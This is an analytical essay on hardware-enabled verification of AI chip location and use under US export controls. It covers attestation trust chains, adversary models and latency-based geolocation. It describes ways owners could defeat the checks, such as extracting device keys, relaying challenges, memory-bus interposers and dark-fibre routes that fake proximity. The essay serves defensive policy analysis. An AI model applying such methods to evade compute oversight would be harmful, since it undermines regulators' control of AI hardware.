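# Adversary models for hardware-enabled verification of AI chip location and use

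## How a chip proves its identity, location and use

Hardware-enabled verification uses functions built into AI chips to check claims about the chips' identity, location and use. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China and some other countries, largely through licences, paperwork and inspections. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as short of money and stuck with outdated technology. They list remote checks on the chips among the cheaper remedies. The Chip Security Act, a bill that cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, would make location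 checks compulsory for exported chips.

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, with an exception for certain US-related parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS sees an unacceptable risk of chips being sent on from Malaysia to places such as China. Suppose a GPU is exported under licence to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and a year later BIS asks the owner to show that it is still there.

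Shipping documents don't prove where a chip ends up. On 30 November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte discussed a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips that had been found in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte had traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer, who received the rack legally in late 2025 with valid export permits and an agreement against resale, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). But Gigabyte traced the rack only after somebody had found it. Smugglers may also be able to forge serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the numbers for screening and a cryptographic reply from the powered-on chip for confirmation.

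Such a reply is an attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware or software it is running. BIS can believe a claim that rests on an attestation only if every component and party in the trust chain behaves honestly. For the Malaysian GPU, this chain has nine links. The last is the verifier, the party that checks the evidence and decides whether to accept the claim.

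### The nine links

Link 1 is the device identity key, a secret number unique to one GPU. Nvidia burns it into fuses in the silicon during manufacture, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia publishes no full specification, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together for the H100 GPU from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted communications. On their reading, one security processor inside the GPU can use the key and nothing else can reach it. The link holds if the key really is unique, if the factory kept no copy, and if no one can read it out of the chip later. An owner who could read it could load it into a second device, leave that device in Malaysia to answer challenges, and ship the original anywhere, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*,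 point out. The key is therefore a root of trust, meaning a component or key that the verifier has to trust because nothing beneath it can check it. (A root of trust can also sit outside the device, as NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* notes; some GPU servers carry a separate controller that checks the GPU's earliest firmware.)

A signature is useful only if the verifier knows whose key made it. Link 2, the certificate chain, ties the key to Nvidia. Each secret key has a public counterpart that anyone can use to check its signatures, and a certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the chain. The bottom one is for the key that signs reports, and the one above it is for the individual GPU. Above those are certificates for the authority that enrolled the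 GPU at manufacture, for the GPU model, and for Nvidia's root authority, which signs its own. The GPU supplies the bottom two certificates, and the driver, the software through which a computer operates the GPU, supplies the rest. Because a corrupted driver could supply a false root certificate, the verifier replaces the one it receives with its own copy. It then checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.

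Link 2 holds only if Nvidia keeps its signing keys secret and enrols only real chips, and if somebody notices a stolen key in time to revoke its certificate. Nvidia may enrol chips at many sites. In the equivalent scheme for its network switch trays, it lists multiple enrolling authorities across its manufacturing facilities.

Link 3 is the measurement of firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs the chip. As the GPU boots, each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next before running it. The GPU also computes a "measurement" of the code, which is a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single bit. It then mixes its fused secret with some of the measurements to derive the attestation key, which signs the reports, so different firmware yields a different key. This assumes that the measured code is the code that runs, and that the first boot code, which nobody can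 patch because it sits in permanent memory, contains no exploitable mistake. Even then, a measurement only identifies the firmware version, and an approved version can still have a vulnerability that nobody has found.

The signed report is link 4. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's outline of the process on Nvidia's forum, begins with the verifier generating a random number. The signed report has to match that number, which stops an owner from replaying an old one. An H100 report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component or setting, plus a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads the approved hashes for those versions from another Nvidia service, checks the signature on the list, and compares the hashes with those in the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in its expected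 state. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* documentation adds a check that the revocation responses for the list's certificates are fresh rather than replayed. Link 4 holds only if the signing key never leaves the chip and the list of approved hashes is correct. Nvidia makes the chip, signs its certificate and publishes the list.

The report then has to pass through link 5, the confidential virtual machine and the driver, to leave the building. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode meant to protect a program and its data from the operating system and the administrator. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual computer that runs inside a TEE. Nvidia's protected GPU mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and the driver that fetches the GPU's report runs in that machine. The verifier therefore needs two documents, one about the GPU and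 another, signed by the main processor, about the virtual machine. Intel's attestation service treats them as independent evidence, checks the Intel processor's document itself and forwards the GPU's to Nvidia.

The chain now also depends on a second manufacturer's root keys. Link 5 holds if Intel's or AMD's protection works, the virtual machine contains the software that the verifier expects, and both documents come from the same server. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine has in effect undermined the GPU's protection too.

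How much a malicious driver matters depends on the claim being checked. The driver can drop or delay a signed report but can't alter it without invalidating the signature, so a check of the chip's identity alone is still reliable, while a claim about what software used the GPU is not. Slowdown is a fairly weak reason to leave confidential computing mode off. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of about 1–3% for running models on a well-configured server, though 10–13% for training on eight GPUs.

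Link 6 is the network path, which runs through the data centre's own equipment and then over the internet. The travel time along this path is the evidence of location. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a fast enough reply rules out a distant chip. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, because, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains, the party that runs the chip's server can add delay but cannot push the time below what the distance requires. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives Kuala Lumpur and Singapore as an example of places awkwardly close to each other on either side of a border. They are only about 300 km apart, while Shanghai is more than 3,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so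 it is much easier to show that a chip in Kuala Lumpur is not in Shanghai than to show that it is not in Singapore.

The path link holds if the verifier assumes a realistic top speed for the connection and the reply comes from the chip it names. An owner might try a relay, passing the challenge to a different device, or to a device elsewhere, so that that device's genuine reply supports a false claim. Relaying over a long distance takes time, which the verifier will notice only if the time limit is tight enough.

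The landmark server is link 7. It must be where the verifier believes it is, keep an accurate clock and report the times it actually measured. IAPS stresses that landmarks are ordinary servers, vulnerable to ordinary break-ins, and that an intruder who controls one can falsify the timings without touching the network. Nvidia itself runs the landmark servers for the location feature it developed for its newer chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

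If all the earlier links have worked, BIS has good evidence that some genuine GPU is near Kuala Lumpur. To learn whether it is *the* GPU in the licence, BIS needs link 8, a chip registry that matches each chip's identifier to its buyer and permitted site. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central one. Malaysia's government would like at least a list of importers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the investment minister told Parliament on 1 December 2026, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported. Registry entries have to be correct from the start and stay correct through resales and repairs. Repairs alone would require a small but steady number of updates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year.

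Link 9 is the verifier's decision. The verifier accepts if the certificates are valid, the firmware matches, the reply is quick and the identifier matches the registry. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip has left Malaysia, since congestion and indirect routes also delay replies from honest chips. A missing reply doesn't show it either, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't answer. Avellar and Grunewald concede that the timing method provides almost no information between export and installation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden place whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. This would make it harder to escape detection by delaying or withholding replies, but it would also mean accusing some honest owners. The last link therefore needs an honest verifier and a rule for inconclusive or missing replies that the verifier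 is prepared to enforce.

### Genuine, here, permitted

This chain can support three claims that people often confuse: that a chip is genuine, that it is in a particular location, and that it has run only permitted work.

Links 1 to 4 establish that a genuine GPU with approved firmware produced a fresh reply, but not where the GPU was. The 72 chips in Shanghai would presumably have passed that test there as easily as in Malaysia, because moving a chip across a border doesn't change the key stored in its fuses.

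Timing alone is also insufficient. A quick reply shows only that some machine is near the landmark, and that machine could be a cheap laptop. A location claim needs timing to establish distance and a key to establish identity. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also combines timing with an identity check, but replaces the key with a GPU fingerprint, a measurable pattern, caused by manufacturing differences, that distinguishes GPUs without a stored secret.

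Use is even harder for a chip to prove than location. Under the US rule of November 2026, a foreign data centre needs a licence if it gives a company with headquarters in China, or with a Chinese parent, access to more than a set amount of computing capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can come under this requirement when their use changes. The Malaysian GPU could therefore break the rules without moving and still pass every location check. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) raises the same objection to Nvidia's tracking tool, which Nvidia now requires of foreign firms that rent out its chips. No measurement inside a GPU can reveal where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. Avellar and Grunewald treat that as a separate problem, end-user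 verification, which they address with corporate records and customer checks.

O'Gara and colleagues divide the verification of a chip's use into measuring how much computing it did, classifying the kind of work (AI training or something else), and checking details such as the training data. A GPU's attestation report covers firmware and settings, but none of these three things. The main processor's attestation document goes a little further by measuring the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, but it doesn't show what data the software read later unless the software was designed to keep a trustworthy record. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a sealed unit with its own processor beside the chip to check compliance with rules on use.

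A claim that a chip did "only permitted work" also has to cover everything it did over some period, including the hours when nobody asked for a report. Even a flawless record from the Malaysian GPU might show only a harmless-looking part of a forbidden job, because a developer can split one large job across several data centres.

### The owner as suspect

Engineers built most of these mechanisms to protect cloud customers' data, not to verify where chips are or how they are used. A hospital, for example, may rent a GPU in a building it doesn't control and worry that the operator will read its patients' records. The TEE keeps the operator out. In the process that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier runs inside the customer's own confidential virtual machine, and if the check fails, the customer can take its data elsewhere. A company that runs its own work on its own chips also has little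 reason to attack their security, because that security protects the company.

In governance, the verifier is instead an outsider, BIS or a foreign government, and the suspect is the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues call this a different kind of threat model, in which the users themselves could be the attackers. A TEE separates the customer from the operator, and it helps that the customer wants that separation to hold. If the customer and operator are the same company, or two companies with a shared interest in deceiving BIS, both sides benefit when the separation fails.

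The consequences of a leak also change. An operator who steals a hospital's data harms that hospital, but an owner who extracts a chip's signing key can forge signatures for any verifier that accepts the key. Denial of service matters more too. Nvidia's protected mode doesn't guarantee that a GPU will keep working, but a cloud operator who switches one off mostly loses a customer. For an owner who wants to hide a chip, switching it off or cutting its link to the landmark may be the simplest option.

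Possession makes it worse, because much of the chain sits inside the suspect's building.

| Link | Component | Who holds it in the Malaysian case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Device identity key | The owner has the chip; Nvidia installed the key |
| 2 | Certificate chain | Nvidia and its factories |
| 3 | Firmware measurement | The owner has the chip; Nvidia writes and signs the firmware |
| 4 | Signed report | The owner has the chip; Nvidia publishes the approved hashes |
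| 5 | Confidential virtual machine and driver | The owner, on a processor that Intel or AMD certifies |
| 6 | Network path | The owner's network, then telecom companies |
| 7 | Landmark server | Nvidia or another operator that the verifier trusts |
| 8 | Chip registry | BIS, if it creates one |
| 9 | Verifier's decision | BIS, or an exporter or auditor on its behalf |

Four kinds of adversary might attack this chain, and they differ in how much of it they control.

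A hostile program controls only its own instructions and data. It might belong to a customer who rents time on the Malaysian GPU and uploads code, but has no administrator's password and no physical access to the machine. The program controls none of the nine links, so it has to find a flaw from the inside, in the firmware or in the isolation between programs, or disguise what it is doing. O'Gara and colleagues mention padding a job with irrelevant computation so that a monitor fails to recognise it as AI work.

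The host's administrator controls the server's software: the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that creates and runs virtual machines) and the network settings. Gu and colleagues assume this adversary can load different firmware onto the GPU, detach it and reassign it from one virtual machine to another. The administrator can also easily add delay to link 6 or send nothing over it. All of this can be done from a keyboard, possibly in another country. The TEE exists to limit what the administrator can achieve with the rest of this control.

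An owner with physical access has all of the administrator's powers, along with control of the circuit boards, memory modules and power supply, and can take as long as an attack needs. The owner can also move the chip to another location. Nvidia's threat model excludes the most invasive attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring, which Gu and colleagues note have a high chance of destroying the silicon. That risk gives a cloud customer some reassurance, but it is less reassuring when the owner has thousands of identical chips and can ruin a few for practice.

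A compromised manufacturer or verifier controls the signing keys in link 2, the lists of approved hashes behind link 4, the landmarks, the registry or the final verdict. The cause might be a thief with a stolen key, a bribed official, or a government that pressures a company in its territory. Who counts as compromised depends on the observer. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors for the United States. Nvidia firmly denies that they could. A compromised manufacturer or verifier can make a false claim look true, or an honest owner look guilty, without touching a chip. The other checks in the chain offer little protection, because most of them rely on a key or service that this adversary may control.

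## Threat models on paper: whom the designs assume they face

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they can do, and which attacks the design is meant to stop. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives Nvidia's threat model for the protected mode of its Hopper chips, which include the H100, and its Blackwell chips. The model covers software attacks, "basic physical attacks", rollback to older software, attacks on the cryptography and the replay of old data. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service.

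### The vendors' line

A lot depends on the words "basic" and "sophisticated", which the white paper does not define by budget or skill level, though it does give some examples. One goal of the protected mode is to stop interposers from leaking data or code over PCIe, which connects the GPU to the main processor, or DDR, the server's main memory. An interposer is a small circuit board that an attacker places between a processor and its memory, or on another connection, to observe or alter the traffic.

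Nvidia's GPU encrypts everything it sends or receives over PCIe, adds a tag that exposes any alteration, and counts messages so that a recorded one fails if somebody resends it. An engineer who clips an ordinary bus analyser onto the connection would record only encrypted data. Nvidia also disables the GPU's debugging port and limits the server's management controller, a small second computer for remote maintenance, to basic readings of the card's health.

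Nvidia can't meet its goal for DDR by itself, because it relies on the memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's processors, and neither company undertakes to stop an interposer there. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported TEE.fail, an interposer attack on DDR5, the newest type of server memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation for the same reason. SecurityWeek quoted the researchers as saying that their attack also breaks GPU attestation, because Nvidia anchors its protected mode in the confidential virtual machine. In the Malaysian case, therefore, no vendor promises to protect link 5 from the owner.

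The exclusion makes commercial sense. Most servers that run confidential virtual machines sit in guarded buildings, and a dishonest administrator can reach thousands of them remotely, while an attacker with an interposer has to open them one at a time. SecurityWeek reported that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically after Battering RAM, an earlier interposer attack. The researchers who developed that attack confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw. A vendor that brought such attacks into scope would probably have to redesign its processors and charge every buyer for a defence that few need.

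AMD's notices suggest that its response to attacks depends on how easily it can fix them, as well as on whether they fall within its threat model. *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes an attack that needs access to the motherboard, and offers no mitigation because the attack is outside the threat model. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and is outside the threat model, but AMD was able to address this one in firmware and released updates in December 2025. A regulator shouldn't assume that a vendor will leave an out-of-scope attack unfixed, but can't count on a fix either.

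Vendors also exclude some attacks that a host administrator can carry out without physical access to the server. AMD's *TDXRay* concerns a tool that runs on the host and infers what a confidential virtual machine is doing from how it accesses memory. AMD classes the techniques as known and out of scope, and advises programmers to write code whose timing and memory use don't depend on secrets.

### Companies, states and thieves

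Policy researchers pointed out the mismatch before the DDR5 experiment. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed using security features on AI chips to enforce export rules. It warned that vendors don't typically design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts, and noted that an "adversary" could simply be a company trying to evade a regulation.

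A RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, also from 2024, reached a similar view of the H100. It found that the chip's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" (quoted in Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Kulp and colleagues wanted more research on mechanisms that could survive in an adversary's possession. They also suggested that the H100's performance counters, which record how hard the chip is working, might serve to meter its use. Nvidia switches those counters off in full protected mode because a spy could use them to infer what a customer is running. A regulator who wanted to use the counters in that mode would need Nvidia to change it.

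FlexHEG is a proposed sealed unit that checks how a chip is used. In *Part II* of their report on it, Petrie and Aarne (2025) base their threat model on the adversary's need for secrecy. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects not to be caught, while an overt one is willing to break the rules openly. They think a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterwards that somebody opened it, is enough against a covert adversary. An overt adversary requires a tamper-responding enclosure, which must erase its secrets or disable the chip before the attacker gets control.

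They then work through four uses of FlexHEG:

- **Domestic oversight.** The adversary is an AI developer with its own data centre or rented chips. Petrie and Aarne treat it as covert, and expect it to involve only a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers. It might buy information about a firmware flaw that it could later pass off as an accident, or tamper with a small number of chips and report them lost.
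- **Treaty verification.** The adversary is a state, still covert, because a state that cheats openly leaves nothing to verify. It could put hundreds of specialists on the job. It might also have helped to design the device, and have slipped in a weakness to a particular kind of laser attack, say.
- **Treaty enforcement.** Here the device has to keep restricting a state that may decide to leave the treaty. Such a state no longer needs to hide, and could assign thousands of experts to finding a flaw and then apply what they learn to its whole stock of chips.
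- **Protection of AI systems.** The owner is on the defender's side, and the adversary is an outsider or a rogue employee who wants to steal a model.

Even an honest chip owner has reason to distrust an enforcement device. Petrie and Aarne worry that a state might plant a backdoor in it to shut down a rival's chips, or to introduce small errors that slow the rival's research, much as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

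The same threat model lists six types of attack. A developer can exploit a firmware bug or a gap in the rule being checked, so that a forbidden job counts as a permitted one. An owner can tamper with the hardware, perhaps to reset a counter of how much computing the chip has done, or secretly connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. Someone else can plant a backdoor during design or manufacture, or steal the keys that authorise devices. The list doesn't include relays, so anyone using it for a location check would have to add them.

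Ansari sorts adversaries by type and resources. Tier 1 covers companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting. Ansari expects them to rely mostly on logical attacks, such as disguising a workload or exploiting a flaw in the licence check, and thinks current techniques can in principle stop these. Tier 2 covers well-funded non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions. They can buy equipment that infers a secret from a chip's power use, or that disturbs its voltage so that a check fails.

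Because of this second tier, Ansari questions one proposed off-switch, which would scatter thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip. The design allows roughly 40,000 transistors for each circuit. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests to Ansari that this leaves little room for defences against power analysis and voltage glitches. A sealed enclosure could concentrate its defences in one place.

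Tier 3 is a nation state with a semiconductor laboratory, which can open chips, probe their wiring and edit their circuits. Ansari argues that such attacks don't scale to thousands of chips, and that the bigger danger is a backdoor inserted at the design or factory stage, which would reach a whole production run. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) concludes that no single existing countermeasure is enough against attacks at those stages.

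The table compares the models. Where a source gives no number of chips, the last column is an inference from the attacker's goal.

| Model | Access | Need for secrecy | Resources | Chips to subvert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's protected mode | Host software and basic physical access | High, to keep customers | Ordinary equipment such as a bus analyser | One, if it holds the customer's data |
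| Intel's and AMD's TEEs | Host software, with no physical attack | High, to keep customers | Software skills | One server, if it holds the customer's data |
| 2024 contexts: minimal, covert, open | Physical, in the harder cases | High in the covert context, low in the open one | Up to a well-resourced attacker | Every chip run without a licence |
| FlexHEG: domestic oversight | Own data centre, or remote through a cloud | High | A few trusted employees | Few enough to report as lost |
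| FlexHEG: treaty verification | Own data centres, perhaps also design and manufacture | High | Hundreds of specialists | Few enough to escape inspection, unless a flaw is built in |
| FlexHEG: treaty enforcement | Full possession | None after an open breach | Thousands of experts | Thousands or millions |
| FlexHEG: protection of AI systems | Outsider or rogue employee | Usually high | From one employee to a state | One |
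| Tier 1: commercial | Possession, but mostly logical attacks | High | A company's | Every chip whose use it wants to hide |
| Tier 2: non-state | Physical | Lower, in a permissive jurisdiction | Commercial attack equipment | A selected few |
| Tier 3: nation state | Physical, and perhaps the supply chain | High if inspectors can visit | Semiconductor laboratories | A few by hand, or a whole production run by backdoor |

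### One chip or thousands

The last column matters because most of these designs can't make an attack impossible, only expensive to repeat. A simple inequality, which is not from any of these sources, shows how the number of chips enters. Suppose an attacker subverts *n* chips and gains *v* from each. Finding a method costs *F*, applying it costs *c* per chip, and the attacker has a probability *p* of getting caught and paying a penalty *L*. The attack is worthwhile if

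$$nv > F + nc + pL$$

An operating licence makes the attacker spend *c* on every chip. If a chip stops working without a valid licence, and the only way around that is delicate laboratory work, an owner who wants to run 10,000 unlicensed chips has to repeat the work 10,000 times and replace the chips it ruins. According to Petrie and Aarne, feasibility would depend on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each modification takes. If the owner finds a firmware flaw instead, *c* falls almost to zero, and having many chips to unlock is no longer an obstacle.

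The per-chip cost of an attack hardly matters to someone stealing a secret. If a model's weights are on one server, breaking into that server is enough to get all of them, so a method that is very expensive per chip may still be cheap overall.

Faking chip locations may require one stolen key per chip or only a single stolen key. Suppose an owner wants to conceal a rack of 72 chips in Shanghai by sending false replies from Malaysia. If the registry expects a separate reply from each chip, an owner using stolen device keys would need all 72. A thief with the manufacturer's enrolment key could instead certify new false devices without touching any of the 72 chips, but the registry would still have to accept the new identities.

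O'Gara and colleagues describe how a developer could cheat on AI training with a few compromised chips rather than thousands. If a rule limits how many chips a developer may connect, the developer could train copies of one model in several permitted clusters and use a few compromised devices to carry the averaged updates between them. The other chips could stay untouched. Ansari's point that circuit editing doesn't scale is therefore much less reassuring for this rule than for a licence on every chip.

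The number of chips an owner tampers with also affects the chance of detection. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips, and inspectors examine 100 at random and always recognise a tampered one. If the owner has tampered with 10 chips, the inspectors will miss all of them about 90% of the time. If the owner has tampered with 1,000, that will happen about once in 40,000 inspections. Random inspection is therefore good for catching an owner who evades licences on a large scale, but not one who needs only a single key or a small bridge.

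Ordinary chip failures help hide a small operation. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45% a year, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 each year. An inspector who wanted to rule out tampering would have to ask for the broken chips as well.

### What counts as secure enough

Petrie and Aarne want circumvention to cost more than it gains "for most actors in most circumstances", and they rely on intelligence work, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers as well as the hardware. Ansari would apply the cost test to companies and non-state groups. For states, Ansari proposes a standard modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which a state may succeed in attacking its own chips, but the attack should leave evidence for inspectors to find.

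O'Gara and colleagues set a higher standard. They want mechanisms to withstand skilled, well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Under the strictest version, no tampering, however sophisticated, would bypass the check and leave the chip working.

The case for the higher bar is that a government may not care how much an attack costs. A smuggler compares that cost with the resale value of a chip, but a state that believes AI will decide a military contest might spend far more than the chips are worth. "Most actors" could easily leave out the one or two states that a treaty exists to restrain. Evidence of tampering doesn't help much against an overt adversary either. The *pL* term in the inequality no longer deters a state that has already decided to accept the penalty, so the hardware itself has to withstand the attack.

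Petrie and Aarne cite a weak precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, as an agreement with imperfect verification that still made secret violations harder through impromptu inspections. But the convention has no standing inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after ratifying it. If anything, the Soviet programme supports those who want more than deterrence against states.

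Requiring the higher bar would also cause delay. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Petrie and Aarne estimated that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on an integrated FlexHEG until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI. A regulator who refused to rely on anything weaker would have no hardware checks in the meantime, and smugglers already operate without having to defeat any. CNAS suggested introducing the mechanisms in stages, with export licences that depend on the chip's destination and security features.

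For export controls, that seems the most sensible way to settle the argument. A tamper-evident chip may be good enough in Malaysia if inspectors can visit and the owner has a business there to lose. It is not good enough once the chip is in Shanghai, where US inspectors cannot visit and a broken seal does the owner no harm. The same owner could be a covert adversary before the chip is diverted and an overt one afterward. A design meant to stop the chip from working after diversion therefore has to withstand an overt adversary, even if the first buyer looks harmless.

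Designers do plan for the strongest states when protecting AI models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that would use strict partitioning and one-way data links to protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers, and RAND considers them buildable with proven technology. This standard is hard to apply to chip verification because the guards at such a facility work for the defender, while those at the Malaysian data centre work for the suspect.

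*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes relying less on security inside the owner's chips. States would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse evidence without exposing private data. According to the proposal, this is possible within a few years with serious effort. The added hardware would still sit in the suspect's building and need its own threat model, but it could be simpler than a GPU and open to inspection by both sides.

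Whichever standard a government chooses, it needs to know what the attacks cost, and it can't get that from a threat model on paper. Petrie and Aarne list the factors that determine the cost of a large physical attack without giving values for them. Ansari calls editing or probing thousands of chips "economically implausible" but doesn't estimate the cost per chip. A design that would be adequate at the cost a regulator assumed could be useless if the true cost per chip were a tenth of that.

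Interposers show how quickly such an assumption can become outdated. The first two attacks that Intel lists worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory, and university researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, not a state laboratory, then extended the attacks to DDR5. A company could presumably hire people with the same skills, so Ansari's expectation that companies will mostly stick to logical attacks depends more on their fear of getting caught than on any lack of ability.

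Assumptions about secrecy are just as uncertain. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to confide in only a few employees, but their example of corporate deception, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, involved dozens.

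## Location by response time: the physics and the measurements

Most links in the trust chain hold only if an attack costs more than the attacker is willing to spend. Timing is a partial exception, because no attacker can send a signal faster than light, whatever their budget. But this only limits the distance to the device that replied, which may not be the chip in question, and a verifier can easily lose some of that protection when converting response time into distance.

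### From milliseconds to kilometres

Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur sends a random number to a chip and receives a signed reply after a round-trip time *t*. The signal has to cover the distance *d* twice, and the chip spends some time *p* preparing its answer. No route is shorter than the straight line, and no signal travels faster than some top speed *v*, so

$$t \ge \frac{2d}{v} + p$$

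Since *p* can't be negative, it follows that

$$d \le \frac{vt}{2}$$

The responder is therefore somewhere inside a circle around the landmark, with a radius of half *t* times the signal speed. This holds even if the route and preparation time are unknown, because detours, congestion and slow signing only enlarge the circle.

Signals in fibre travel at 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be. Radio and laser signals through air or space travel at close to 300 km per millisecond, so each millisecond adds about 150 km. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore and roughly 1,900 km from the island of Hainan, the nearest part of China.

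| Round trip | Radius at fibre speed | Radius at light speed | What the reply rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 ms | 79 km | 118 km | Singapore and China |
| 2.5 ms | 250 km | 375 km | China; Singapore only if the signal used fibre |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | China, but not Singapore |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | China, only if the signal used fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Neither, although at fibre speed it still rules out Shanghai |

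Brass and Aarne's 2024 proposal for IAPS uses the fibre speed, and suggests switching to light speed if radio or satellite links become a concern. In one of their examples, a chip in Tokyo reaches a landmark in Osaka in 4.665 ms one way. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. At light speed, the radius grows to 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka. After experimenting with real ping times, Brass and Aarne guessed that honest chips might fail the check in more than half of cases under the light-speed limit. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip, so using the safer limit is mainly a matter of paying for more landmarks.

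Their other example is a chip resold to a company in Shanghai. Its signal takes 24.24 ms to reach Osaka, more than three times as long as the distance requires in fibre. The resulting circle has a radius of 4,848 km, which doesn't rule out China, so the regulator investigates.

### Fast routes and slow replies

The literature seems to disagree about whether an owner can make a chip look closer than it is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, by Alpay and Alpay (June 2026), says that a dishonest host can only lengthen the reply time. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could shorten the reply time, and so make a chip appear to be somewhere else, by using dark fibre, which is spare optical cable that a customer can lease for its own traffic.

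Both can be right because they refer to different limits. Internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. Brass and Aarne give the example of a packet that travels 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. A verifier that applies the physical formula to such traffic gets circles much larger than necessary. It could instead calibrate by measuring how long ordinary traffic takes between known places, and use those measurements to draw tighter circles.

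Suppose calibration shows that a 10 ms round trip normally means a distance of at most 600 km. An owner with a nearly straight private fibre could reply in 10 ms from almost 1,000 km away, with the signal still travelling well below the speed of light, and the landmark would wrongly place the chip within 600 km. A later IAPS design memo proposes a calibration curve that about 95% of observed measurements satisfy. Roughly one in twenty ordinary measurements would then break the limit with no attacker involved, and an attacker would arrange to break it every time.

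Alpay and Alpay's limit can be beaten too. It assumes that signals travel at no more than two-thirds of light speed, which they call conservative. That is true for internet traffic, but a microwave or laser link could be up to 50% faster. Only the limits in the table's light-speed column hold for every route.

Leasing a fast route isn't expensive by the standards of chip smuggling. Brass and Aarne estimated that a single strand of dark fibre costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. For a chip in Kaliningrad that is supposed to be about 100 km away in Gdansk, they estimated a total of $7,800 to $117,000 a month. One strand would serve every chip in the building, so the cost per chip falls as the smuggler adds chips. The memo's counterargument, that an unusual route might show up in network records, is fair, but a regulator would need access to those records and a reason to look.

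Ordinary internet delays can make a response time useless as evidence of location. Brass and Aarne found an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. For a 356 ms round trip, the formula gives a radius of 35,600 km. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the measurement doesn't rule out any location.

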